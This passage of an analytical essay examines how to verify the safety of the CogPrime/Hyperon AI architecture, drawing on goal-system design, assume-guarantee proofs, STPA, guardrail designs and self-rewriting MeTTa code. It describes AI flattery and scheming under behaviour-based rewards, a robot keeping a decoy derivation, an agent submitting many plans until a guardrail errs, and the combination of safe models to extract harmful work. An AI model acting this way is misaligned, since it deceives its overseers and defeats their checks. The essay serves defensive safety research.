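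This could happen because the AI doesn't look far enough ahead. It may have the right top goal, such as carrying out people's requests in a way they would accept, but fail to notice that its plan violates that goal. Yudkowsky thinks this is manageable, because a simple check on how many grams of matter an action will affect could prompt the AI to think harder about the consequences. He also argues that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that people would object, and that developers would see many smaller mistakes of this kind in the laboratory first. This is reassuring only if the AI's understanding of people grows along with its engineering skill.

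It could also happen because the designers made solving the problem a top goal. People want a proof for other reasons, and those reasons limit what they would do to get one. If the designers give the AI only the goal of finding a proof, it won't have those limits. Yudkowsky considers it extremely reckless to make solving the Riemann Hypothesis an AI's only top goal, but he thinks people often propose milder versions of the same mistake when they want to control an AI.

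"Please the teacher" looks like one of these milder versions. The designers presumably want a pleased teacher because it suggests that the robot is learning to behave well. If they make it an ubergoal, the system has no link to that reason, so PLN can't infer that flattery defeats the purpose. Protecting the robot's body raises the same problem. As a subgoal, it would matter only because a broken robot can't learn or help anyone, so the robot could sacrifice an arm to stop a shelf from falling on a child. If it is an ubergoal instead, it competes with the child's safety, and what the robot does depends on the goals' weights.

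Yudkowsky uses an imaginary planet to illustrate the value of keeping a subgoal linked to its parent goal. Two political factions there argue bitterly about which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI can revise "drive on the right" in response to new accident figures if it stores the rule as a subgoal of "fewer accidents", but not if it stores it as a top goal.

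Subgoals can also go out of date. Suppose a CogPrime robot is building a tower for a teacher, and the teacher goes home. The parent goal stops passing currency to the subgoal, but the subgoal still holds 100 units. If it passes on 20% per round and needs 30 units to stay in the attentional focus, it won't drop out until the sixth round, and currency from other Atoms could keep it there longer. Yudkowsky's remedy is to verify the path from the top goal to the subgoal. This would take little computation in CogPrime, since checking a path of five links before an important action takes only five look-ups. The check would catch the outdated tower subgoal, but it couldn't catch a mistake in the top goal.

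Some subgoals help with so many different goals that they are likely to appear whatever the designers choose. Yudkowsky's main example is becoming more effective, and staying in existence is another. He doesn't think these subgoals are fatal to the project, and notes that a mind whose goal was to end its own existence wouldn't try to survive. But an analyst can't rule out that a system will try to gain resources just because its list of ubergoals doesn't mention them.

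For a few cases, Yudkowsky suggests rules without exceptions, which he calls ethical injunctions. They make sense when an AI is more likely to break a rule by mistake than for a good reason. For example, he suggests that a young AI should never try to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers. A developer could apply such a rule in CogPrime by removing forbidden actions before the system compares scores, so that it could not choose one however much currency was assigned to it. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that has already lost its good goals may disregard injunctions, so the developer would have to enforce the rule from outside the goal system.

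### LeCun's cost module

CogPrime keeps its goals in a store that several processes can change. Putting them in a separate module might seem safer. Yann LeCun proposed an architecture of this kind in 2022. The abstract of his proposal, quoted in the blog post *On A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence by Yann LeCun* (2025), describes a configurable model of the world and behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation.

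The motivation comes from a cost module, which gives each situation *s* a number for how bad it is:

cost(*s*) = intrinsic cost(*s*) + critic(*s*)

The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as pain or hunger. It is hard-wired, so learning can't change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Another module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts what will happen, and the cost module scores the prediction. The system adjusts the sequence to lower the cost, takes the first action and then repeats the process to choose the next one.

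This gives an analyst one fixed piece of code that contains all the basic drives, and no equivalent of PLN or concept creation can add to it. But somebody has to write that code, and they can get it wrong. LeCun suggests that the system could feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, to encourage empathy. If the code detects joy by looking for smiles, the robot will flatter people again, because of a mistake it can't unlearn. If the code relies on the learned world model to recognise joy, the meaning of its input may shift as the model learns, even though the code stays the same. The critic can also wrongly predict low costs for things that merely accompanied low costs in the past.

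LeCun has said that his architecture could lead to AI that is controllable, steerable and kind. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) agrees that it could, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem first. Nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives us good reason to expect that kind of behaviour from a highly capable system. LeCun briefly suggests some drives but doesn't explain how to program them. Byrnes argues that an AI built on those suggestions would probably be indifferent to human welfare and have reasons to deceive people and escape their control.

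His criticism seems right. Reviewers can see exactly where the goals should be, in the cost module, but LeCun leaves most of the module's contents for others to work out. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address the problem. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody builds it, because finding its flaws is good practice for judging safety proposals written by AI systems.

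In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta built parts of what he had described, using a world model called V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms. The system looks for movements that minimise its cost function, which measures how far the predicted result is from a picture of the goal. That works for moving a cup, but a picture of a pleased teacher could equally show a teacher who is being polite.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

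Byrnes divides a brain-like AI into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem corresponds to the cortex and several other brain regions, and learns everything from scratch. The Steering Subsystem corresponds mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains the innate drives. Programmers would write the Steering Subsystem, while the Learning Subsystem would acquire its content through training.

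Suppose the Learning Subsystem produces the thought of complimenting the teacher. Learned predictors turn this thought into a short scorecard, which might include the chance of a smile. The Steering Subsystem uses the scorecard to decide whether the thought is worth pursuing, without access to the thought's full meaning. Afterwards, it compares the predictions with what happened, and the predictors adjust.

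The Learning Subsystem forms the concept "the teacher is pleased" only after training begins, so although the programmers can write code in advance to detect a smile, they don't know which pattern in the trained system will stand for a pleased teacher. Human brains presumably face the same difficulty, yet many people care whether a friend is really pleased and would be upset to learn that the friend's smile was fake. So some arrangement of innate drives can produce this concern, and Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how.

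In 2025, he argued that rewards based only on outward behaviour and its results tend to produce scheming. If an AI loses reward whenever someone catches it lying, it can learn to avoid getting caught. A better reward might also depend on what the AI is thinking, but then the programmers need a way to read its thoughts. At the end of 2025 he called for a research field on designing reward functions, so he still regarded the problem he had raised about LeCun's design as unsolved.

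A developer could use CogPrime's explicit links to withhold reward from any compliment whose path to "please the teacher" depends only on a smile. But the robot might then learn to store a respectable-looking derivation alongside the one it acts on. To check for this, the developer could remove the links in the respectable-looking derivation from a copy of the system and see whether the copy still gives the compliment.

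## Arguing from checked parts to a safe whole

After these checks, an analyst might have calibration figures for PLN, a proof that ECAN's currency adds up, and a record of which goals led to which actions. None of these shows what the robot will do in a room full of children. Goertzel doesn't expect a rigorous answer yet, because he thinks mathematics can't adequately analyse how such complex systems behave in the real world. Engineers have found rigorous answers for smaller systems, and their method makes it fairly clear what CogPrime lacks.

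### The assume-guarantee rule

An assume-guarantee contract is a statement that a module keeps a promise as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation

⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩

which means that module *M* keeps promise *P* wherever assumption *A* holds. Suppose a robot's arm controller keeps a tower of blocks upright as long as it receives the position of the top block to within a centimetre. Suppose also that the camera reports positions to within a centimetre, whatever the arm does. Then the arm and the camera together keep the tower upright. In general:

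if ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together keep *P*.

The "true" means that the second module needs no assumption. If the arm and the camera have 1,000 states each, the combination has up to a million, but an analyst who uses this rule with a simple assumption doesn't have to examine them all.

Writing contracts also exposes gaps. In the house with the frozen pipes, the thermostat protects the pipes only if nothing except the boiler heats the hall. An analyst who wrote down that assumption would have looked for something that guaranteed it and found nothing.

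*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for programs that communicate with each other, the rule is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe combination, and complete, meaning that for any safe combination there is some assumption that would prove it safe. But the completeness proof uses the whole second module as the assumption, which saves no work. The rule is useful only when a much shorter assumption will do, such as "to within a centimetre". ECAN's importance values affect nearly every step PLN takes, so the shortest adequate assumption about ECAN may be almost as long as a description of ECAN.

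### When two promises depend on each other

In CogPrime, most modules would need assumptions about each other. The rule for that case looks like this:

- Module 1 keeps promise *G*₁ if assumption *A*₁ holds.
- Module 2 keeps promise *G*₂ if assumption *A*₂ holds.
- *G*₂ implies *A*₁, and *G*₁ implies *A*₂.
- So the combination keeps both *G*₁ and *G*₂.

As it stands, this reasoning is circular. Suppose ECAN guarantees that no Atom's balance will fall below zero, provided the goal system never requests more than a balance contains, and the goal system guarantees that it will never request too much, provided no balance is negative. Each guarantee depends on the other. If a balance starts at −50 and the goal system requests ten units from it, both guarantees fail even though neither module has violated its contract.

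Induction over time steps can fix this. The analyst has to show that:

1. No balance is negative at the start.
2. If no balance is negative at step *t*, every request at step *t* is within its balance.
3. If every request at step *t* is within its balance, no balance is negative at step *t* + 1.

The good starting state makes the first requests acceptable, those requests keep the next balances above zero, and the same pattern repeats at every later step. If anything went wrong, there would be a first failure. Everything before it would have been in order, so the module that failed would have broken its contract.

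*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces this kind of argument to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981. Its own method, designed for computer networks, adds times to the promises, so a promise might specify what a component will have done by step 5.

The induction works only if each module reacts to what the others did earlier, and CogPrime's design doesn't ensure that. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, an active item in memory can reactivate the item that activated it, and new perceptions and actions can occur while it is still working. Two processes could therefore each rely on a value that the other is changing. A developer could make all the processes work in rounds, reading a fixed copy of the AtomSpace and saving their changes at the end of each round. That would slow down the help they give each other, and Goertzel wants that help to arrive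 without unreasonable delays.

The argument also fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen, because there is no first moment at which such a guarantee fails. Suppose ECAN guarantees that it will give a safety warning more importance once PLN has used it, and PLN guarantees that it will use the warning once ECAN has made it important enough. Both modules can wait forever without violating either guarantee, and the robot never processes the warning.

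Keeping every promise so far may not be enough either. In *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), two components depend on each other in this way, and the proof has to rule out what the paper calls a "one-way street", where a component has broken no promise but can't keep its promises in future. For example, a robot holding a block in each hand has broken no promise, but it can no longer steady a tower that starts to lean.

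Another way to avoid circular reasoning is to start with a guarantee that needs no assumption. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) includes a rule of this kind for systems whose probabilities aren't known exactly. The analyst proves an unconditional guarantee about one module, uses it to prove a guarantee about the other, then returns to the first module and uses that second guarantee to establish the desired property. The result holds only for values of the unknown quantities that satisfy all three steps. If one step requires a robot's arm to move slower than 10 centimetres per second and another requires it to move faster than 15, no speed satisfies both, so the rule can't establish the property.

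### Bob's tuxedo

Goertzel's preschool example shows what happens without written contracts. PLN takes a rule from MOSES, that older men in ties tend not to become regular visitors, and extends it to Bob, who is wearing a tuxedo.

Suppose the robot has met 30 older men in ties, and 27 of them never became regulars. MOSES can accurately give its rule a strength of 0.9, and PLN can correctly treat tuxedos as similar to ties. But the conclusion about Bob requires the rule to hold for formal clothes in general, and the strength MOSES reported applies only to ties. The rule would fail for Bob if the men in ties were school inspectors and he is the new music teacher.

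No module checks the result. MOSES completed its task when it found a high-scoring rule, and PLN completed its task when it applied its inference rules correctly. Action selection takes the truth value it receives as given.

The mistake could matter even though the conclusion sounds trivial. Suppose someone tells the robot that Bob is allergic to peanuts. Because Bob seems unlikely to return, the system gives this fact little long-term importance and deletes it when memory runs short. Bob starts work the following week, and the robot, which no longer has a record of his allergy, could give him a snack containing peanuts.

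An analyst who wrote contracts for MOSES and PLN would notice that PLN assumes more than MOSES guarantees. One remedy is to attach to each MOSES rule a description of the cases it came from, and require PLN to lower its confidence when it applies the rule beyond those cases. Under the formula *n*/(*n* + 10), the 30 men in ties give a confidence of 0.75, while direct evidence about tuxedos gives 0 because the robot has never met anyone wearing one. PLN could reasonably assign a confidence between the two, as long as it is below 0.75.

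### Counting the same ten episodes twice

In the tuxedo example, PLN stretches a rule too far. Modules can also make the system overconfident by agreeing with each other.

Suppose the robot has built a tower beside a toddler ten times, and each time the toddler left the tower alone. The developers let it build beside toddlers unsupervised only if its confidence that toddlers leave towers alone is at least 0.6. With *k* = 10, reaching that confidence requires 15 observations.

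PLN calculates a confidence of 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5 from the ten episodes. MOSES learns a rule from the same ten episodes and also gets 0.5. If the system treats the two results as independent evidence when it merges them, it adds the counts and gets 20/(20 + 10), or about 0.67. That passes the threshold, so the robot starts building although it has no new evidence.

The merged count of 20 is wrong, because a count is the number of observations, as Goertzel notes in *how to best think of the 'confidence' in simple truth value* (2017), and the robot has had only ten episodes. The error grows with the number of modules. If *m* modules each report on the same ten episodes, the merged confidence is *m*/(*m* + 1), so five modules would produce 0.83. At 95% confidence, ten episodes without an accident are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four. Treating them as twenty would wrongly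 lower that limit to about one in seven.

PLN's designers knew about this problem. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2008), the book that sets out the method, shows that a reasoner can cause it through its own inferences. In the book's example, PLN starts with an estimate that 70% to 90% of Americans are human. It uses this to infer how many Americans are silly, reasons back from that to how many are human, and merges the result with the original estimate. After several rounds, the estimate settles at roughly 43% to 56%, without any new observations of Americans.

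The book's main remedy is the inference trail, a list of the statements that influenced an Atom's truth value. PLN can detect that two estimates share evidence by checking whether their trails overlap. If they do, the recommended default is to merge the estimates but keep the larger count instead of the sum. In the toddler example, this would correctly leave the count at ten and the confidence at 0.5.

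But the trail might not reveal the overlap. Atoms that come from outside the system, or from concept creation that doesn't use inference, start with empty trails. MOSES finds its rules by search, so they might also start with empty trails when the system converts them into logical links. PLN would then detect no overlap. Trails also have a fixed length, and the book suggests 10 or 20 entries. The ten toddler episodes alone would fill a ten-entry trail. The book quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang's remark that when the circle is large enough, "it's called coherence", and accepts that some circular reasoning will get through.

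According to trueagi-io's *Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN)*, every statement in the Hyperon version of PLN has an evidence ID, which the software uses to detect overlapping evidence. The user supplies the IDs. trueagi-io's *PLN wiki* recommends a different number for each input, but allows a user who knows that two inputs are dependent to give them the same one. A user would therefore get the mistaken value of 0.67 unless they knew that MOSES and PLN had relied on the same ten episodes and gave both inputs the same ID.

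Goertzel (2017), in *inference trails*, argues that careful, deliberate reasoning needs trails or something better, while large-scale background reasoning can let the multiple counting "come out in the wash". This sensibly saves memory, but in a shared AtomSpace the careful reasoning can use background conclusions affected by multiple counting. Goertzel also describes the more thorough option of storing an inference's complete history in a separate AtomSpace.

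A simpler fix would be for every module to report which episodes it used. If PLN used episodes 1 to 10 and MOSES used episodes 6 to 15, there are 15 different episodes:

|*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂| = |*E*₁| + |*E*₂| − |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂| = 10 + 10 − 5 = 15

The confidence is then 15/25 = 0.6, and the robot may build. Adding the counts would have given 0.67, and keeping only the larger count would have given 0.5. But long lists of episodes take up memory, so a developer might keep them only for conclusions that can affect people.

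### Accidents in which every part works

The systems engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that accidents can happen without any component failing. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system so that it stays within safe limits, and accidents as the result of inadequate control.

One of her standard examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from the sensors in its legs, which jolted as they unfolded. The software would have treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements, but nobody had made sure that it would ignore the signals.

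Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, draws the control loops, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could occur. Because the method starts with losses, the analyst can use it even on modules too entangled to check separately.

Take the CogPrime loop for building a tower. The camera adds percepts to the AtomSpace, PLN and ECAN work on them, and action selection chooses a procedure. The arm then moves a block, which changes what the camera sees. The loss to avoid is an injured child, and the hazard is an unstable tower with a child beside it. STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

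| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when it should | A tower starts to lean towards a child, and the robot doesn't steady it |
| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The robot adds a block while a child sits beside the tower |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot checks for children, spends ten seconds learning a procedure, then places the block after a child has arrived |
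| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot lets go of a block before the block is stable |

Next, the analyst asks why the robot might add a block while a child is there. Perhaps the AtomSpace still contains "the child is asleep", recorded ten minutes ago with a strength of 0.95. Perhaps the camera reported the child, but ECAN gave the report too little importance for PLN to consider it. The robot's arm may have blocked the camera, and the system may have treated the lack of a report as a sign that nobody was there. Or the system may have counted ten toddler episodes twice. In each case, every module could have passed its own tests.

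The analyst can now write a safety constraint. For example, the robot may release a block only if an image less than half a second old shows the whole area within a metre of the tower, with no child in it. A toddler running at a metre per second covers half a metre in half a second, and a tower 40 centimetres high can hit someone about 40 centimetres away when it falls. These distances add up to 90 centimetres, so the one-metre limit leaves a small margin as long as blocks don't roll.

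STPA doesn't prove that the robot meets the constraint, and analysts can still overlook hazards. But it helps them find assumptions that a contract should include, such as how old an image may be. Analysts can easily miss these assumptions if they start with the modules and test what each is supposed to do.

### Do safe AI components combine safely?

Researchers have also studied this question for language models and agents built from them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an attacker can get harmful work out of two models even if neither would produce it alone. One model is capable but refuses harmful requests, while the other is willing but weak. The attacker gives the capable model only the parts that are difficult but look innocent. The 2024 models are now out of date, but the method doesn't depend on any particular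 model.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a more general result about capabilities. Suppose the preschool robot's perception module has seen a teacher type the code for the gate, and its motor module can press buttons. Neither ability opens the gate by itself. To find out what a combination can do, start with its capabilities, add whatever they jointly make possible, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the closure, written cl:

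- cl({code}) = {code}
- cl({press buttons}) = {press buttons}
- cl({code, press buttons}) = {code, press buttons, open gate}

If opening the gate is forbidden, two modules that are each safe alone are unsafe together. Spera shows that this can't happen in a model where each new capability depends on only one earlier capability. It can happen once even a single rule requires two capabilities at the same time.

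Such rules are common. Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tasks from public benchmarks, and 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. This shows that capabilities often combine, but not that the combinations are often dangerous. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security experts already knew the basic effect, and says the paper contributes a precise version for AI agents and ways to calculate what a combination can do. Spera works for a company and a provisional patent covers the methods, but readers can check the proof themselves.

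However, Spera's claim is too broad when it says that architectures which check components separately and then combine them have no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem shows only that one type of guarantee, "this module can't do anything forbidden by itself", doesn't carry over to the combination. Assume-guarantee contracts use guarantees about what a module passes to others. If the perception module is guaranteed never to store a gate code, and no other module can get one, the closure of the whole robot doesn't include opening the gate. The analyst still has to list the rules by which capabilities combine, which would be very hard for CogPrime because it keeps learning new procedures.

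Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, are even more pessimistic and conclude that no algorithm can determine for every agent whether it is safe. They consider agents that use a computer to run programs and decide what to do next from the results. One such agent runs a harmless program *p* and then, if *p* finishes, a dangerous program *q*, so it is unsafe exactly when *p* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish, so none can determine for every *p* whether this agent is safe. Franco and Gershenson also show that any predictor of safety must be wrong about some agent, by constructing one that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

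With limits on memory and running time, the question can be answered, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. They also state that agents provably safe alone can behave unsafely in a group.

These results apply to CogPrime in principle, since MOSES writes programs and Goertzel's formal model of the memory can be general enough to run any program. But they concern methods that must give the right answer for every agent. A developer building one robot needs a proof only for that robot, and can choose a design that makes the proof possible. For example, they could reject any MOSES program that might run for more than 1,000 steps. This would rule out some harmless programs, but every accepted program would finish. A checker that may answer "not proven" can avoid mistakes it would make if it always had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

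The experimental evidence is more directly about groups of language models. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports three types of failure in systems where models respond one after another or have their answers combined:

- The result can change dramatically when the same models respond in a different order.
- Later models can repeat an early judgement whether or not it is right.
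- A system can meet a standard of fairness by giving up on its task. A lender that rejects every applicant treats all groups equally, for example.

The failures appeared in several model families and sizes, and larger models made the effects stronger. When an early judgement spreads between models, the effect is similar to double counting, because agreement between models that have copied each other isn't independent evidence. The paper also argues that the pattern of interaction mainly determines whether a system is safe. The failures show that interaction matters, but not that it matters more than the quality of the individual models.

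Nobody has run comparable experiments on a complete CogPrime system. Still, the findings on language models give good reason to reject the argument that a system must be safe because every module passed its tests. They leave open whether modules could be combined safely if developers designed the connections between them for that purpose.

### Designs that separate proposing from checking

Some researchers want to build AI systems that way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. Before the system acts, the verifier must prove that, according to the world model, the action meets the specification. The proof may be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of harm is less than one in a million.

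For the tower, the world model would describe how blocks fall and children move, and the specification would forbid a block from hitting a child. The module that plans the tower could be arbitrarily complicated and entangled, because the proof would cover its plan and not its reasoning. People would have to trust the world model, the specification and the proof checker, which could be quite small.

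This division is much better for safety than CogPrime's, but the first two components, the world model and the specification, are still the hardest to build. The world model has to cover everything relevant, including toddlers, who are harder to model than blocks. Goertzel's objection that nobody can precisely define "safe" applies to the specification. The approach therefore seems most promising for narrow tasks where engineers can describe both the surroundings and the harm.

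Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different division in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. It could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

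Weighing several theories can make the guardrail more cautious. Suppose it gives an 80% probability to the theory that a toddler will ignore the tower, in which case the chance of injury is 0.1%. It gives 20% to the theory that the toddler likes to knock things over, in which case the chance is 10%. The overall risk is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0208

or about 2%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

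In CogPrime, the robot's goals can affect its estimate of the risk. A goal with plenty of currency raises the importance of related Atoms, and PLN may use those Atoms but leave out a warning. Bengio's proposal separates the estimate from the agent's goals, and the connection between the two systems can be narrow, with a proposed action going in and a probability coming out.

An agent can still exploit mistakes in the guardrail if it can keep submitting plans. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. This is the same selection effect that makes MOSES's training scores unreliable. A contract for the guardrail should therefore limit the number of attempts. The proposal also depends on training a powerful predictor that has no goals,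 and whether anyone can do that is an open question.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues applied assume-guarantee reasoning to a system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aeroplane's position from camera images. The network was too complex to include in the proof, so they started from the requirement that the aeroplane stay on the taxiway and worked backwards. They calculated the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that would be enough to guarantee this, meaning the one that rules out as little as possible. Engineers can then test the network against this assumption, or watch for violations while the aeroplane is moving.

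This replaces the impossible question of whether the network is correct with the more manageable one of whether it ever makes the mistakes that matter. The proof doesn't show that the network will satisfy the assumption on a foggy morning, so the safety case still relies on testing to establish that.

A Simplex architecture provides a fallback when an assumption fails. A complicated controller normally runs the machine, but a simple, verified one takes over before the machine can reach an unsafe state. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines this with assume-guarantee contracts that each cover one update period. If a controller updates every tenth of a second, its contract has to guarantee safety only until the next update, and induction extends the guarantee to the whole run. The approach works well when a safe fallback exists. A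 robot building a tower can usually put down its block and stop, but stopping isn't safe for a robot carrying a child out of a burning building.

### What CogPrime's interfaces would need

All of these designs give up some of the close coupling that Goertzel wants. The assume-guarantee rule needs certain properties from the connections between modules, and a developer could add most of them to CogPrime:

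| What the rule needs | CogPrime as designed | What a developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| The contracts cover every way one module can affect another | All the main processes share the AtomSpace | Permissions that limit which process can write what |
| Each assumption is much simpler than the module it describes | PLN depends on a huge number of importance values | A short list of warnings that PLN always considers |
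| Modules read and write in a definite order | Processes overlap | Rounds in which everyone reads the same copy |
| Evidence keeps a record of its source | PLN's trails are short and sometimes empty | Episode lists from every module |
| The system can detect a broken assumption while it runs | PLN can detect some overlapping or conflicting evidence | A monitor that stops the arm |

Imposing all of this between PLN, ECAN, the goal system and concept creation would take a lot of work, and if Goertzel is right about synergy, it would also make the system less intelligent. It would be more practical to leave those four alone and put the strict interface between them and the robot's arm. A small gate would receive each proposed movement and a recent camera image, and allow the movement only if it met constraints such as the one about children within a metre. The rest of CogPrime could use the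 same images but couldn't write to the gate.

The gate's contract would need an assumption about the camera but none about PLN's reasoning or ECAN's priorities. If PLN counted ten episodes twice and concluded that toddlers never touch towers, the gate would still not release a block beside a toddler. An analyst could check every case the gate handles if it used a limited number of distances and speeds, and could test the camera separately.

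A gate can only stop movements, so it wouldn't make the robot steady a leaning tower. Steadying the tower would require a second verified controller that could start movements. The gate also can't detect harm that doesn't show up in positions and speeds. It would stop the robot from dropping a block on a child, but not from forgetting Bob's allergy or persuading a teacher to open the gate to the street.

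## Keeping the analysis valid when the system learns or rewrites itself

The gate in front of the robot's arm could stay verified while the rest of the system learned, as long as nothing in the AtomSpace could modify the gate. Most of the other checks apply only to the version of the system the analyst examined. CogPrime is supposed to learn continuously, and Hyperon's developers also want Hyperon to rewrite its own code, so the analyst has to know which results each kind of change invalidates.

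### Which checks each change undoes

The table runs from the changes that undo least to the changes that undo most.

| Change | Example | What the analyst has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | The robot records that Bob teaches music | Queries and conclusions that depend on those facts, and calibration tests if the surroundings have changed |
| New learned programs | MOSES finds a new way to stack blocks | Tests or an exhaustive check of the new program, and the list of what it makes possible together with other abilities |
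| Changed inference control | PLN tries different lines of reasoning first | Calibration, tests for answers that PLN misses, and tests of whether ECAN brings up the relevant facts |
| Changed module code | A developer replaces PLN's deduction rule | Every proof and test of that module, and every contract that relies on it |
| Changed goals | "Please the teacher" gets a new meaning or weight | Every trace from an action to a goal, and the safety case as a whole |

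New facts don't invalidate the proofs about PLN's arithmetic, but they can make test results out of date. For example, if the robot moves from a preschool to a hospital, its calibration figures still describe how it performed in the preschool, even though nobody has changed the code.

Checking a new program from MOSES takes fairly little computation if the program has few inputs, so a computer could check it before the system uses it. Changes to inference control are easier to overlook, because every rule still works as before. Suppose PLN used to look for reasons why a tower might fall before it looked for reasons why the teacher would like it. If PLN now searches in the opposite order and runs out of time, it may miss the danger of the tower falling on someone, even if all its conclusions are valid.

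Checking changed module code is slow. Model checking the satellite with three breakable thrusters took Dennis's team 79 minutes, so a thousand rewrites that each needed such a check would take 55 days on the same laptop. Developers who insist on full checks therefore limit how fast the system can improve itself.

Changed goals come last because every proof about the code remains valid, but the proven properties may no longer make the system safer. For example, well-calibrated reasoning is reassuring if a robot wants to help children, but alarming if its goals change and it no longer does.

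In CogPrime, a small change can also cause a bigger one. PLN chooses its next step partly from records of earlier inferences, so new records can alter inference control. Subgoals depend on ordinary logical links, so a new fact can change which subgoals the robot pursues even if the ubergoals stay the same. The analyst therefore has to classify a change by what it affects, whichever process made it. It helps to store with each check a list of the Atoms and code it depended on, so the computer can mark the check as out of date when any of them changes.

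### Programs that other programs can rewrite

In MeTTa, learning a fact is hard to separate from changing code. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes MeTTa programs as rules for rewriting the network of Atoms. The rules are also stored in such a network, so one program can rewrite another.

Suppose a planning program has to keep towers at least 100 centimetres from children. In MeTTa, this could be a single Atom:

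```
(= (safe-distance) 100)
```

An inspector can find this definition with an ordinary query. But any program with access to it could also change it with two instructions, written here with the operation names from MeTTa's formal definition:

```
(remAtom (= (safe-distance) 100))
(addAtom (= (safe-distance) 10))
```

That definition comes from *Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023), which describes the state of a running system as four collections: incoming queries, the knowledge base, a workspace and the output. Under its rules, if a program runs only the second instruction, both definitions stay in the knowledge base, and a request for the safe distance returns both 100 and 10. An inspector who looked only for the original would find it in place. An instruction to add an Atom can also be stored in the knowledge base, where it stays after it has run and can run again. So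 an engineer who deletes the new definition, but not the instruction that created it, may find that the definition has returned a moment later.

Some changes don't show up in a program's text. MeTTa can call functions written in other languages, including entire neural networks, and queries can't look inside these functions. Goertzel and colleagues report a case in which a developer had used a comma to mean a pair. Someone then changed the built-in "match" function so that a comma meant a query with several parts, and the developer's program stopped working although nobody had edited it. Basic MeTTa also doesn't require types, the labels that many languages use to reject mismatched data in advance. If a definition is missing, it runs as far as it can without reporting an error.

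Self-rewriting is already happening on a small scale. Goertzel told Shapira about OmegaClaw, an agent with a language model and a symbolic memory, controlled by about 200 lines of MeTTa. When a user suggests an improvement, the agent can rewrite its code during the conversation. Its memory records how it has changed itself, which should help an inspector. But its rewrites have occasionally stopped it from working, so its developers now have it test each change on a clone first.

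Testing a rewrite on a clone is a sensible precaution against changes that break the agent immediately, but it is much weaker against rare faults. If a rewrite causes harm in one out of 10,000 conversations, there is a 97% chance that 300 test conversations with the clone will not reveal it. The test also doesn't settle who decides whether the new behaviour is acceptable, and an agent with a faulty goal might approve a faulty change.

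### The claim that developers can verify MeTTa code before it runs

Hyperon's developers translate MeTTa programs into an intermediate language, MeTTa-IL, before running them on different kinds of machine. In DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel says MeTTa-IL's design makes a program's behaviour unambiguous, so that people can verify properties before deployment.

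Proving what a program will do requires an unambiguous language, because otherwise two machines might run the program differently. Someone still has to state the property to be proved, build a checker and find a proof, and Goertzel gives no example of a property that anyone has verified in this way.

Meredith and colleagues say a formal definition lets developers prove that translating a program into another language preserves its behaviour, and provides a basis for type checking and model checking. They acknowledge that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two MeTTa programs behave the same. They also acknowledge that MeTTa's state includes more than the program text, which makes it harder to analyse a program without running it, though they think it would be fairly easy to design a version without this problem.

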